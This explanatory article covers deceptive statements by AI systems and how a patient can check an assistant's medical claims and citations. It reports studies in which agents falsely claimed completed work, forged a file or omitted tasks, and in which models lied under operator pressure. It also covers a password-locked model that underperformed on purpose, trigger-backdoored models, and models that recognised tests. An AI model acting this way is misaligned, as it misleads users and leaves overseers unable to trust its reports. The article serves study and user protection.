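# Deceptive statements by AI systems and how a person can verify what they say about the world

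## What counts as deception, and which claims a listener cannot check

An AI system deceives when it makes a statement that tends to leave a person with a false belief, even though the system has information to the contrary. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. People ask the assistants about law, money and medicine, and many of the answers concern things they cannot observe directly. Verifying such an answer means finding out whether it is true, though sometimes it also matters whether the answer was the system's own best reading of the evidence.

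Suppose a 62-year-old woman who lives far from the nearest specialist gives an AI assistant her scan report and blood results and asks what they mean. The assistant answers that the spots on her liver are bowel cancer that has spread, and that she has a 60% chance of dying within two years. The first claim is a diagnosis, about what is in her liver now, and the second is a prognosis, about what will happen to her. Both may be right, but she would see the same words if the assistant had misread the report or told her something other than its own reading of it.

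### Lies, misleading truths, errors and inventions

Four terms distinguish the possibilities. They rely on the idea that a system "represents" a claim as true. Roughly, this means the system gives that claim consistently when nothing pushes it towards another answer.

- A lie is a statement that contradicts what the system itself represents as true. Suppose the company that runs the assistant sells urgent consultations and has instructed it to alarm users. Without that instruction, the assistant reads the woman's papers and answers that the spots are harmless cysts. With it, the assistant tells her they are cancer.
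- A deceptive statement tends to create a false belief and comes from a system that has information to the contrary. It may be literally true. If the assistant represents the spots as cancer and tells her only that many people have spots on the liver that never harm them, every word is correct, and she will probably conclude that she is well.
- An honest error is a false statement that agrees with what the system represents as true. The assistant takes cysts for cancer, and would give the same answer to anyone who showed it the same papers.
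- A fabrication is an invented detail, source or result that the system presents as real, whether or not it represents the thing as false. The assistant backs its 60% with a study of 2,300 patients that nobody ever carried out.

These categories overlap. Most lies are also deceptive, and a fabricated study can be a lie or a kind of honest error, depending on what the system represents as true, which the text alone seldom settles. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft method for auditing AI systems. It notes that a transcript rarely reveals whether a system invented a source or misrepresented a real one, so the method scores both under one heading. Even a careful written definition leaves many borderline cases. In the paper, two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, judged the same 120 conversations for deception against the same ten written criteria. At least one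 model marked 36 of the conversations as failing, but both marked only 10 of those. Opus 4.7 more often objected to mild concessions made to an insistent user, and GPT-5.5 to literal factual slips.

Researchers also disagree about whether a lie requires intent. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, follow a definition from philosophy, in which lying means making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, leave intent out. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model says Toronto, they count that as a lie, although it misleads nobody. They also count a false answer that a model gives in a moment of confusion, provided the model usually gets the matter right.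 They use this definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle expose with access to the model alone, without knowing anything about the subject.

The definition of a lie in the list above likewise does not mention intent. The two positions differ less in measurement than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues do not test each answer for intent either. They write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and infer intent from the scenario.

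### How researchers ascribe a belief to a model

Ren and colleagues test whether a model contradicts its own belief by comparing its answers with and without pressure. Each test item uses a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They give the model a scenario in which it has a reason to state the opposite. Separately, they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions on related details. Another model translates each answer into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and an answer under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict or show that the model lacks the knowledge, the researchers record no belief and do not count a lie.

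An investigator could check the woman's case in the same way, by giving the model the same scan report and blood results without the company's instruction, asking three times what the spots are, and then asking which test a doctor would order next. If the model answered "harmless cysts" each time and proposed no urgent test, the alarming answer on the woman's screen would look very much like a lie. She could hardly do this herself, because users normally cannot see a company's instructions to its assistant, let alone remove them.

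The comparison works only if the evidence stays the same. If she had mentioned bleeding and weight loss in only one conversation, a different answer would be a reasonable change of mind, so Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that offer new evidence. They also measure only falsehoods that a model states outright, so the true remark about people whose liver spots never harm them would pass their test.

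Some evidence suggests that this procedure detects something real. After each of GPT-4o's answers, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked the model whether that answer had been honest. Its reply matched their own label for 83.6% of the answers they had classed as either honest or lying. However, this result covers only one model, and the admissions come from the same model that lied.

The main objection is that some models may have no stable belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, and they use consistency instead, which larger models show more often. Wang and colleagues met a harder form of the problem when they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Its wrong answers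 look like lies because it does better on the same problems with the password. But the model normally answers without the password, and it may then represent the wrong answers as right, or it may have different beliefs in different contexts and none that holds generally.

Wang and colleagues consider their evidence against these readings significant but not definitive. They showed the model its own solutions, still without the password, and asked it whether the solutions contained false statements. Its suspicion scores separated wrong solutions from right ones fairly well (0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When they let the model write the user's next message, it conceded an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. Because concessions were only about twice as likely after wrong solutions, they are weak evidence of what the model "really"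 believed.

Fogliato and colleagues leave belief out. They compare a system's statements with a declared reference basis, and object when a statement conflicts with that basis or claims more than it supports. For the woman, the natural basis would be her scan report. If the report calls the spots "suspicious" and the assistant states flatly that they are cancer, the answer claims more than the report supports, whatever the model represents as true. This approach avoids the philosophical problems with attributing belief to a system, but it cannot distinguish an honest error from a lie.

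### Truth and sincerity

Whether a statement is true is separate from whether the system represents it as true. In the table, the assistant always says that the spots are bowel cancer that has spread.

| | The spots are bowel cancer | The spots are harmless cysts |
|---|---|---|
| **The system represents them as cancer** | True and sincere | Honest error |
| **The system represents them as cysts** | A lie that happens to be true | A lie that is also false |

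An AI system can be wrong without lying, for example because it has little information about the person asking. In Tanatarova (2026), *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, a dentist describes patients who arrive worried about expensive work because of what a chatbot said about a photograph of their teeth. The chatbot may have mistaken a dark stain for a cavity.

A less familiar case is a lie that happens to be true. The assistant represents the spots as cysts but tells the woman they are cancer because it was instructed to, and a laboratory later finds cancer in a tissue sample. The diagnosis was correct only by luck. The assistant would have alarmed her whatever her scan showed, so its answer gave her no information about her liver, and she has no reason to rely on its next one.

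Whether the assistant's statement is true and whether the assistant meant it therefore need separate evidence. A tissue sample would answer the first question (the column of the table) but not the second (the row). Asking the assistant again under neutral conditions bears on the second, and could at best establish that it meant what it said. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Her treatment depends on whether the statement is true. Whether the assistant meant it matters when she decides how much to trust everything else it has told her, including the 60%, which no tissue sample can confirm.

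### Why the listener cannot simply look

Wang and colleagues argue that honesty matters most when people cannot easily check an answer. A listener may lack access to the facts for four reasons, and all four apply to the woman.

She has the scan report but lacks the expertise to judge whether its wording supports the assistant's reading. A radiologist could do so in minutes, so she needs access to one rather than more information.

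She also lacks the instruments to check the diagnosis. A written report describes how spots look on an image, but finding out whether they contain cancer cells may take a biopsy and laboratory tests, so expertise alone would not be enough. The assistant lacks these instruments too, and it inferred its diagnosis from the same few pages she has.

Other facts exist, but somebody else holds them. The 60% may be based on earlier patients' records, which she has no right to see, and she cannot see the company's instructions to its assistant either. In an extreme version of this situation, Wang and colleagues trained a model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny having received any. A person who cannot read the cipher sees a string of odd letters and a polite denial, and cannot tell whether the denial is honest.

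Finally, the claim may be about the future. Nobody can look up whether she will be alive in two years, however much money or training they have. The outcome will be known too late for the decisions she has to make now. Even then, a single outcome would not show that 60% was the right figure, since a 60% forecast allows for either outcome.

### How many people ask

The situation is common, at least in its milder forms. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand laboratory results. Of those who used them for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat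 helpful, though most of them could not test its accuracy.

Other polls found similar figures, though they asked about different periods. KFF (2026), a US health-policy organisation, found in May that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts use at any time in the past year at 32%. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025 that put use in the previous 30 days at roughly a quarter.

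The largest numbers come from OpenAI's own counts of ChatGPT use. Health care accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages in January, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week had health-related questions. The figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

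Many of these people doubt that they could spot a false answer. In KFF's May poll, 44% of all adults were not too confident, or not at all confident, that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Monthly users were more likely to be confident (69%) than people who used AI for health occasionally or never (51%), but the poll did not test their ability. Some people also have difficulty seeing a doctor who could check the answer. Among people who had used AI for health information, 19% told KFF in March that a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and 18% cited not having a regular provider.

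## How often AI systems say what they have reason to think false

Measured rates of deception range from zero to more than 60%, depending on the model and on how hard the researchers tried to provoke it. In most tests, researchers give a model a reason to mislead someone and count how often it does. The results can be used to compare models, but not to estimate the chance that a particular answer in ordinary use is a lie. A few newer measurements come closer to ordinary use.

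### Lies under pressure

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, counts outright lies. It compares a model's neutral answers with its answer under pressure, as described above, on 1,500 items. The researchers keep 500 of them private so that they can detect when a model does well only on the public ones.

People wrote the pressure situations because the ones language models produced were poor and too similar. Some are requests for invented statistics or disinformation, and others are requests to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. In the type closest to the woman's case, the operator privately gives the model the facts in its instructions and encourages it to tell the user something else.

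On a single attempt at each item, lying rates ranged from 13.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. When the researchers ran each item ten times and counted it as a lie if any of the ten answers was one, GPT-4o's rate rose to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 42.1%. (The paper's text counts 30 models, but its full results list 32.)

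A model can have a low lying rate on MASK without being honest, because MASK counts only definite statements as lies. The researchers record a hedge such as "some people say" as an evasion. The small Llama model answered honestly on 13.9% of the items, and on another 73% it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share of honest answers, at 47.6%.

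The finding mentioned earlier, that more computing power in training improves accuracy but not honesty, comes from 27 models. The rank correlation between computing power and the accuracy of a model's beliefs was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60. Part of this negative correlation may be an artefact, since small models more often have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the items on which a model had no belief, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative, and on the ten-attempt measure it disappeared. The evidence that more computing power does not cure lying is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes lying.

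The rates are high partly because the researchers selected situations that drew a deceptive answer, and dropped or rewrote those that failed this or their other criteria. The automatic scoring is also imperfect. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, it matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used 334 MASK items to test three newer models that anyone can download. With no added instruction to lie, Qwen3-32B deceived on 27% of the items, GLM-4.7-Flash on 22% and GPT-OSS-20B on 8%. These figures can't be added to the 2025 ranking because the study used only two of the six types of situation and a different judge, an AI model that also read the tested model's written reasoning.

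### False reports of finished work

A false statement about what an AI system has just done is harder to notice than one about the US poverty rate, which anyone can look up. Such statements matter more as people hand over whole tasks to "agents", AI systems that work through many steps using email, files and other software. The user normally sees the agent's report but not the steps behind it.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested whether such reports match what the agent did. They turned 257 tasks in simulated everyday applications into 477 variants, each with one of six kinds of pressure: a notice from someone in authority conflicts with the user's request, the agent learns that it may lose future work, a sponsor favours certain products, the user has a mistaken premise, a file is damaged, or a quota limits how often the agent can query a service. The agent could still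 report honestly in every variant. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the agent's report with the log, judging each statement only by what the agent could have known when it wrote it.

| Model | Runs with a clear verdict | Judged deceptive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 114 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 77 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 62 | 15.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 66 | 14.2% |
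| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 59 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 29 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 10 | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 7 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the deceptive reports contained an outright false claim. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota while trying to clear out a mailbox and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Other reports left something out. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.

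The rates depend on the judge, which was one of the nine models under test. It reached no clear verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs. If all 72 were deceptive, which is unlikely, Astra's rate would be about 17% rather than 1.7%. A low rate can therefore depend heavily on how undecided runs are counted.

Developers now measure the same failing in their own models and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes programming tasks in which the company counted false claims about completed actions, checks and access to tools. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship from June, made such claims four times as often as Astra, released in September. In a second test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search but disabled the search tool. Sol failed to mention in its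 final answer that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra.

OpenAI chose the programming tasks because they were likely to draw out dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. It warns that the programming results do not match rates in real use. The ratios also don't show how often the better model fails. Their direction is the same as in AgentDecept, where Sol's rate was about nine times Astra's.

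Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, measured the largest improvement. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. But Apollo does not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about how well the model is aligned, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. A model may behave worse when it does not recognise a test.

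### Closer to everyday use

To estimate what happens outside such tests, OpenAI uses real past conversations, which nobody designed to provoke a lie. It removes the last answer from each conversation, has a new model write a replacement, and uses an automatic monitor to label the new answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) applies the method to ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. From the replay, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for comparing many categories. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

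To evaluate Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own employees. The monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's answers (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It flagged milder misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's answers and 19.46% of Sol's. These figures cover eleven categories of misbehaviour, of which deception is only one, so they don't measure how often the models lie. Still, OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical mild cases, which suggests that small exaggerations are much more common than serious ones in this kind of work. The rates may not apply to very different uses, such as answering a patient's questions about her liver.

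### Whether confidence gives deception away

A person who cannot check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds. To test whether that works, Asad and colleagues asked models to rate each answer on "belief", how likely it was to be factually correct, and "commitment", how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Both ratings used a ten-step scale, which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

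For Qwen and GLM, average commitment exceeded average belief in every group of deceptive answers and fell below it in every group of other answers. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer with maximum certainty in a set of ethical scenarios, its commitment averaged 0.85 and its belief 0.05. Commitment also exceeded belief when the models gave deceptive answers without being asked to.

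How sure an answer sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true, and sounding sure may even help a false answer persuade people. Volunteers compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same question without seeing the answers' commitment ratings. In 78% of the comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer rated higher for commitment. Those answers may also have differed in other ways, so the result does not prove that commitment persuaded the volunteers.

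The belief rating was more useful. When the models had no instruction to lie, it separated Qwen's deceptive answers from the others with scores of 0.88 and 0.86 on two benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GLM's scores were 0.72 and 0.83. The original prompt alone does not explain the ratings. When the researchers showed the models their own answers in a fresh conversation, Qwen and GLM still gave the deceptive ones a lower average belief (0.16 to 0.56) than the others (0.77 to 0.81).

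The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. The training seems to have changed what the models represent as true, so their false answers resemble honest errors, which a rating of the model's own belief cannot expose.

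The woman could ask her assistant the same question, how likely the diagnosis is to be factually correct, even if it stated the diagnosis firmly. A low figure would be a good reason for doubt, but a high one should reassure her much less, because the assistant may be mistaken and the company's instructions may cover that question too.

### Where the false statements come from

Researchers and developers point to three main causes, and a single case can involve all of them.

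One cause of false statements is training that rewards answers for looking good. Developers improve a model by having people or other programs grade its answers, then making highly graded behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false report can get as high a grade as a true one. In an example from AgentDecept, a user wanted an agent to forward the label for returning a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues note that the second agent received the higher score for completing the task. Nobody used that score to train a model, but training on scores like it would make such forgeries more likely.

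Some experimental evidence suggests that training can have this effect without anyone intending it. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the preferred answer was unethical. The examples contained no instruction to deceive and no confidence ratings. After training, the share of deceptive answers that the model rated as very firmly defensible rose from 5% to 40% on a separate benchmark, while its average belief in them hardly changed. However, this training was deliberately bad, and the experiment does not show how much commercial training contributes.

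Instructions from whoever deploys the system are a more direct cause. In the woman's case, the company tells the assistant to alarm users, and the assistant complies. In AgentDecept, most models gave more deceptive reports in response to notices that invoked authority than under any other kind of pressure. In one task, the agent received a supposed compliance notice with instructions to leave certain songs out of a playlist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed and reported the job as done without mentioning the omissions. Instructions can also make models more honest. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty scores of two older Llama models rose by 12.2% and 8.8%.

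Zhang and colleagues also varied when such a notice arrived. They reran 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving the notice at the start, this time giving the notice two turns later. The model deceived the user in 12 of 23 judged runs. An early notice may shape the agent's whole plan, and a later one may have less influence because the work is already under way. But some decline was likely on any rerun, because the researchers had picked only tasks that ended in deception the first time.

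The third cause is pressure to finish the task. OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour in its programming traffic to models being too eager to finish the work and tending to treat anything not clearly forbidden as permitted. In one case from the GPT-5.6 card, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when, according to OpenAI, it knew that it had not. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had simply been given the expected answer. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is part of the cause.

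Longer or harder work does not always bring more deception, though. In AgentDecept, query quotas led to especially long runs for DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen but to comparatively few deceptive reports. Damaged files and failing tools led to more. An agent that meets an obstacle must either report the failure or cover it up, and the models seem to differ mainly in which they do.

### Error or deception?

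Some of what these studies count as deception may be error. An agent that reports a deletion that never happened may have lost track of its own work. This doubt applies to much of AgentDecept, where false claims made up 343 of the 414 deceptive reports whose type the judge settled. The written requirement for a false claim was only that the log contradict it, although the judge also saw what the agent had observed by then. For concealment or evasive wording, the judge had to find that the agent already knew of the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a report misleads the user and make no claim about intent.

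Other cases are hard to explain as mistakes. The agent that forged a return label had received a message that the attachment was unreadable, and the draft included Sol's claim of a check it had not done. Asad and colleagues also told their judge to exclude ordinary errors, and its verdicts on deceptive answers agreed well with human annotators' (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect). "Deception" therefore describes part of the evidence well, but the headline rates probably include some cases of confusion.

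Reddy, Zhu, Khan and colleagues argue in *Deception in clinical large language models* (*Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) that deception is a safety risk distinct from hallucination, which is unintended fabrication. They define deception as a model misrepresenting its reasoning or abilities in a way that makes its output more credible or agreeable to the user. They do not claim that models have humanlike intent.

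One example is a care robot in nursing homes whose ChatGPT-based software said that it could set medication reminders, which it could not, and encouraged residents to rely on it. A resident who did so could miss a dose, whether or not the claim was deceptive. Whether it was deceptive in the sense used here depends on whether the software had information about its real functions. If it had none, the claim was a fabrication and perhaps an honest error.

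The second example fits the definition better. Researchers asked several models to write a letter advising patients to switch from a brand-name medicine to its generic counterpart to avoid side effects. The models recognised that the two were pharmacologically identical, so the advice made no sense, but leading systems wrote the letter every time. They were following a request, but they had information that contradicted the letter, and a patient who read it would form a false belief.

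The distinction affects the remedy. Better medical knowledge might help with a misread scan, but it would not have prevented the letter, because the models already had the relevant fact. How often either problem occurs in clinical use is unknown. Reddy and colleagues found no figures specific to health care on how common deception is.

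## Splitting a claim into parts and checking its sources

The woman has to check the answer she got, because a general rate of deception can't show whether that particular answer is true. It is hard to check as a whole because it combines several claims, and refuting each would take a different kind of evidence. Once she separates the claims, she can see which ones she can settle at home and which need a doctor or a laboratory.

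### The four claims in the answer

To reach its diagnosis and its 60%, the assistant needed her scan report and figures from other patients, so the answer contains four claims.

| Claim | What would show it false | Which check can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The scan report supports the diagnosis | Weaker wording than the assistant's, or wording about something else | Reading the report, with a doctor's help if necessary |
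| The spots are bowel cancer that has spread | Tissue from the spots that turns out to be something else | A biopsy |
| Of patients with this cancer, 60% die within two years | Different published figures | Looking up the source |
| Her own chance of dying within two years is 60% | Good evidence that patients like her do much better or worse | A check of the forecast, which can support the figure but never confirm it |

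The claims are connected, but if one is false the others may still be true. If the assistant misread the report, the spots may still be cancer, and she has only lost one reason for thinking so. If the spots are cysts, the published figure may be accurate but not apply to her.

Small doubts about each claim also add up. Suppose she thinks the diagnosis is 90% likely to be right, the published figure is 90% likely to be accurate if the diagnosis is right, and the figure is 90% likely to apply to her if both of those are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

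Her first question also matters. If she asks how long people live with bowel cancer that has spread to the liver, her question assumes the diagnosis, and the assistant may not challenge it. Doctors noticed this pattern in *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how language models respond to patients' mistaken assumptions. When a user framed a question around an assumed diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the models accepted it and answered without first exploring the other symptoms.

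Even when a model corrects a false assumption, the correction can be easy to miss. The doctors looked at ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. Ten answers are a small sample, but the woman can easily take the precaution of asking what else might explain the spots before she asks about survival.

### Comparing the answer with the record

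She can start with the scan report, since she already has it. She can ask the assistant to quote the exact sentences it relied on, then look for them in her copy. This takes no medical knowledge because she only has to match the wording.

Judging whether the sentences support the diagnosis is harder. If the report calls the spots "suspicious" and does not mention the bowel, the assistant got its certainty and its claim that the cancer began in the bowel from somewhere else, perhaps from the blood results, and she should ask where. She should also read the lines around each quotation, because an accurate quotation can mislead if it leaves out a following sentence that recommends further tests.

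If a claim matches its source, that shows only that the assistant reported the source accurately, and the source itself may be wrong. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested whether 20 language models could detect such errors. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one of these recommendations was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet drink cold milk. The researchers also used short invented cases and health myths from Reddit.

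Across all this material, the models accepted the false content in 31.7% of 158,000 plainly worded prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the Reddit myths. The researchers conclude that the models tend to accept claims written in confident clinical language. However, the notes and the Reddit posts contained different false claims, and the myths may already have appeared in the models' training data.

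A cleaner comparison keeps the claim the same and changes only the prompt. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt added that a senior doctor endorsed the claim. The appeal to authority therefore had a small effect.

The researchers asked the models whether a text contained medically incorrect information, so the models missed errors that they had been told to look for. News reports and Mount Sinai's announcement instead describe the models as repeating or passing on the errors. The study does not measure how often models repeat an error in a summary. That rate could be higher, since a model asked only to summarise a note has not been told to look for mistakes.

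Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while some smaller models accepted more than 60%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

An accurate summary of a false record is still false. If a typist left the "no" out of "no suspicious lesions", or the clinic sent the woman another patient's report, the assistant could summarise the document perfectly and still be wrong about her liver. This would be an honest error, and she could not detect it by comparing the answer with the report. She can check the name, date of birth and scan date on the report, and ask the radiology department to confirm the text. To find out whether the radiologist read the images correctly, she would need a second reading of them or a biopsy.

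### Whether the cited source exists

The woman can ask five questions about the study that the assistant cites for its 60%, in an order that saves work:

- Does it exist?
- Does it contain the figure?
- Does it apply to her?
- Is it sound and up to date?
- Does it have the same origin as the other sources?

To find out whether the study exists, she can search for its exact title in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of medical papers. If the reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, she can enter it on the DOI website. The authors, title, journal and year should all match, because an invented reference may combine real researchers and a real journal with a made-up title. If the search fails, she can look at the journal's own list of articles for that year, in case the assistant got the title slightly wrong.

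She finds nothing, because the study is made up. This removes the evidence for the 60% figure but does not show that the figure is wrong, since the assistant may have attached an invented reference to a number that is roughly right. She now has good reason to check every other reference the assistant gives her.

Invented references are common enough to make the search worthwhile. For a study in *BMJ Open* (2026), Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They ran the test in February 2025, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. An answer counted as problematic if someone who followed it without professional advice could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment.

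Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They found 30% "somewhat" problematic and 19.6% "highly" problematic, a total of 49.6%, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, writes in ScienceAlert that the experts rated 32% of the answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of the answers to closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. The chatbots did better on cancer and vaccines than on the other subjects, but about a quarter of their answers on these two subjects were still problematic.

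The researchers also asked 25 times for a list of ten scientific references, and no list was fully accurate. The median score for completeness was 40%, and the middle half of the scores lay between 20% and 67%. Eickhoff describes errors that included wrong authors, broken links, and papers that do not exist.

These results probably overstate the problem for someone who asks a neutral question today. The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the models they tested are now old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2 among them.

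*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers that newer models gave about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of the eight each, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. None of the 44 answers contained potentially harmful advice.

References seem to have improved less. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, which covers questions about a skin condition, the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so a reader would have no cited sources to check for those answers.

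### Whether the source contains the figure

Suppose the woman tells the assistant that she cannot find the study. It apologises and offers a journal article, a cancer charity's page and a news story instead. All three exist, but she still has to open them and look for the 60% figure.

Many people may stop before checking the sources. Eickhoff observes that references look like proof, so a reader who sees a neat list has little reason to doubt the text above it. In *Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions*, most answers included references, mainly to government and institutional sources. Such links can look reassuring, but a respectable address does not show that the page supports the claim.

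Some evidence links checking with better judgement. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire in six studies with 1,341 participants. It measures, among other things, how inclined people are to verify what an AI system tells them. People with higher scores checked in more ways and more often, and judged more accurately whether a chatbot's statements were true. They may also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that checking made them more accurate. The questionnaire covers more than opening links, and its scores do not measure what share of users open them.

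A figure's meaning can change between a study and a report about it, even when no chatbot is involved. Press coverage of the *BMJ Open* study contains two examples. ScienceUpFirst's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* reports the median completeness score of 40% as the share of cases in which references were free of errors. BMJ Group's announcement gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were highly problematic, whereas Eickhoff gives it as the share that were problematic at all. Both can be right only if none of Grok's answers was merely "somewhat" problematic, so one of them is probably wrong. In each case the number is real and a quick search would find it, but the description of what it measures has changed.

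When the woman finds a figure of 60% in the journal article, she should therefore check what it counts. If 60% of patients *survived* two years, the number would be the same but the meaning would be nearly the opposite of what she was told. She should also check when the two years begin, because a count that starts at an operation leaves out everyone who was too ill to have one. If the article's main table shows that 40% of the patients were alive two years after diagnosis, then 60% had died, and the assistant reported the figure correctly.

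### Whether it applies to her, and whether it is sound

Medical papers usually describe their patients in a table near the start. Suppose the patients in this article had a median age of 74, and all had biopsy-confirmed diagnoses made between 2006 and 2010. The woman is 62 and has no confirmed diagnosis. If younger patients do better, or treatment has improved since 2010, 60% is too high for someone like her even if the spots are cancer. She can tell from these differences that the figure should be lower, but estimating how much lower is a question about forecasting.

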